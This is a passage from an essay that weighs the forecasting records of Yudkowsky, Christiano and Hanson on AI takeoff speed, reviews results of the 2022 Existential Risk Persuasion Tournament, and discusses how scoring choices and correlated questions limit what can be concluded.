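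The scorecard is also a poor guide to the 2021 dialogues, because Hanson and Christiano expected different things. Hanson expected the change to take decades, while Christiano thought AI's impact might eventually double every few months. Yudkowsky could therefore lose to Hanson on computing power and beat Christiano on another question, or beat Hanson and lose to Christiano.

### What the participants have said since

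In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that reality was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position had been. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple an AI system's design could be and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. 1a3orn used the same development as evidence for Hanson, because Yudkowsky had guessed in his earlier debate with Hanson that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind as capable as a human's. Both are partly right, because simple designs worked, as Yudkowsky's side would suggest, but they needed vast amounts of hardware.

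In 2022, Christiano gave a mixed verdict on that debate. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly been closer on how soon powerful AI might come, and that Hanson's method for reaching a much later date had been especially bad. But Yudkowsky had also expected a small group to build AI that took over the world, whereas by 2022 the leading projects cost billions of dollars. One reader objected that small teams at OpenAI had produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano agreed that probably fewer than ten people had built each model, but replied that neither was close to taking over anything and that the teams were growing.

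He doubted that Yudkowsky's record could be evaluated, since he knew of few precise predictions that Yudkowsky would stand behind. In the same discussion, he said much of Yudkowsky's picture of AI doing research and transforming the economy might well come true, but over years instead of months and with huge amounts of computing power.

In late 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected to do better on the bets he was proposing, and that he would move toward Yudkowsky's view even if Yudkowsky's predictions were only as good as his own. But they agreed on only one bet, on the Olympiad, and in 2022, three years before he lost it, Christiano said its result would be "mostly noise".

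He also saw why such bets are rare. Someone who bets quickly knows he has probably missed some arguments, and opponents can use a loss against him more easily than he can boast of a win. These risks help explain why Yudkowsky gave so few numbers, though Christiano faced them too and gave more.

Most later concessions, on both sides, have been about AI improving faster than expected. Yudkowsky admitted that making models larger had taken GPT-4 further than he expected. A colleague at MIRI acknowledged that neither of them had predicted that AI would use language so fluently before it could match people at science. Christiano said in 2025 that progress in AI mathematics had been much faster than his median forecast, and Cotra said in 2026 that she had again underestimated AI's abilities. These admissions are weak evidence of who was right about takeoff, because progress can be faster than both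 sides expected and still be either smooth or jumpy.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided several of these problems by asking many people the same questions in advance. Its 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, with incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

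The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how far the experts beat the superforecasters.

| AI question | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' lead in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
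| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Better language models raised all four results, so the questions aren't independent. If they were, the experts would be ahead by 6 bits, or about 65 to 1. Treating them as a single event, with the average lead of 1.5 bits, reduces the odds to less than 3 to 1.

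Even that advantage disappeared when the institute looked at all the questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI but more wrong about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50.

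The AI and climate experts were different people, but the pattern still suggests a risk in scoring forecasters only on AI, because someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will look perceptive. Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology forecast raises this concern about him, although one prediction from his youth is not enough to confirm it.

Participants outperformed educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, though it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

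The tournament's organizers also checked whether people's accuracy on near-term questions was related to their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore does not support trusting or dismissing someone's estimate of catastrophe based on how well they forecast near-term events.

It does not prove that the two are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides real correlations. If luck accounted for nine-tenths of the differences in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.1, which is too small to detect reliably among 169 people.

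The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so relative to the superforecasters, the experts would gain 3.2 bits if it happens and lose 0.1 if it doesn't.

### One forecast scored several ways

Christiano's forecast for Codex shows how much a verdict can depend on the scorer's choices. Yudkowsky had largely accepted that, on his view, its income "could be anything". The invented forecasts used earlier, both centered on $160 million for 2025 but much wider for Yudkowsky, can serve again here. The scorer has four decisions to make:

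| Decision | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which forecast to score | The path for Codex: Christiano was too low by a factor of 15 | His claim that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year: undecided, but looking better |
| Whether "could be anything" is a forecast | Yes: Yudkowsky leads by 1.1 bits | No: Christiano missed, but Yudkowsky gains nothing |
| Whether to include Cursor and Claude Code, which neither man foresaw | Yes: Yudkowsky leads by 1.1 bits | No: with Copilot alone, Christiano leads by 0.7 bits |
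| What "gradual" means | Income less than triples each year: 2025 fails | Income passes through each level in turn: 2025 passes |

Including the newer products is fairer, because the argument was about how quickly coding AI would become valuable, not one company's sales. Yudkowsky gets credit even for products he didn't foresee, because a wide forecast is a claim that something unforeseen may happen. But he never said how wide his forecast was. The 1.1 bits depend on a width made up for him afterward, and a scorer who wanted a different result could choose another.

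Choosing which forecasts to score is even easier to abuse. Defenders of Yudkowsky can point out that he bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the American market hit its low for the year. Critics can reply, as Christiano did in 2022, that he wrongly bet against the discovery of the Higgs boson. Neither example has much to do with AI, and neither came from a list made beforehand.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether AI progress has been "gradual". In the 2025 discussion, one person argued that AI had gone from barely reasoning to Olympiad gold in eight months, so an old picture of AI shooting past human intelligence might yet look accurate. Others recalled that Yudkowsky had originally defined a fast takeoff as taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Scott Alexander had once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved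 the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, but that was more than four years after models reached the level of an average school student in mathematics.

That is far too slow for Alexander's example and far too fast for the AI revolution that Hanson expected. Pessimists can claim victory if they consider only Hanson's version of "gradual", and gradualists can do the same with Yudkowsky's version of "fast". The fair approach is to judge each forecast by the definition the forecaster used when he made it. Christiano's in 2021 was the four-year doubling of world output, which remains undecided.

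### How many forecasts would be enough

Even a scorer who made all these choices fairly would have too little evidence to say which man is the better forecaster. AI investment, company income, coding tools and benchmark scores all rose together after 2022. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

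Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, ten questions provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under two. We therefore learn very little more about the forecasters by adding questions about the same boom.

It also takes many independent questions to show which of two sensible people is the better forecaster. On the Olympiad question, each man could expect to gain only about 0.04 or 0.05 bits on the other if his own probability was correct. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1, or 4.3 bits, would take roughly 90 to 110 independent questions. Fewer would be needed if the two disagreed more sharply on each one, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had great difficulty finding any such questions.

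Even many good forecasts about AI products would not establish general skill, because they might reflect knowledge of one industry or a habit of expecting fast change during a boom. Distinguishing these from good judgment would require forecasts on unrelated subjects, including some where the exciting outcome didn't happen. Even with such questions and 169 participants, the tournament showed no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters.
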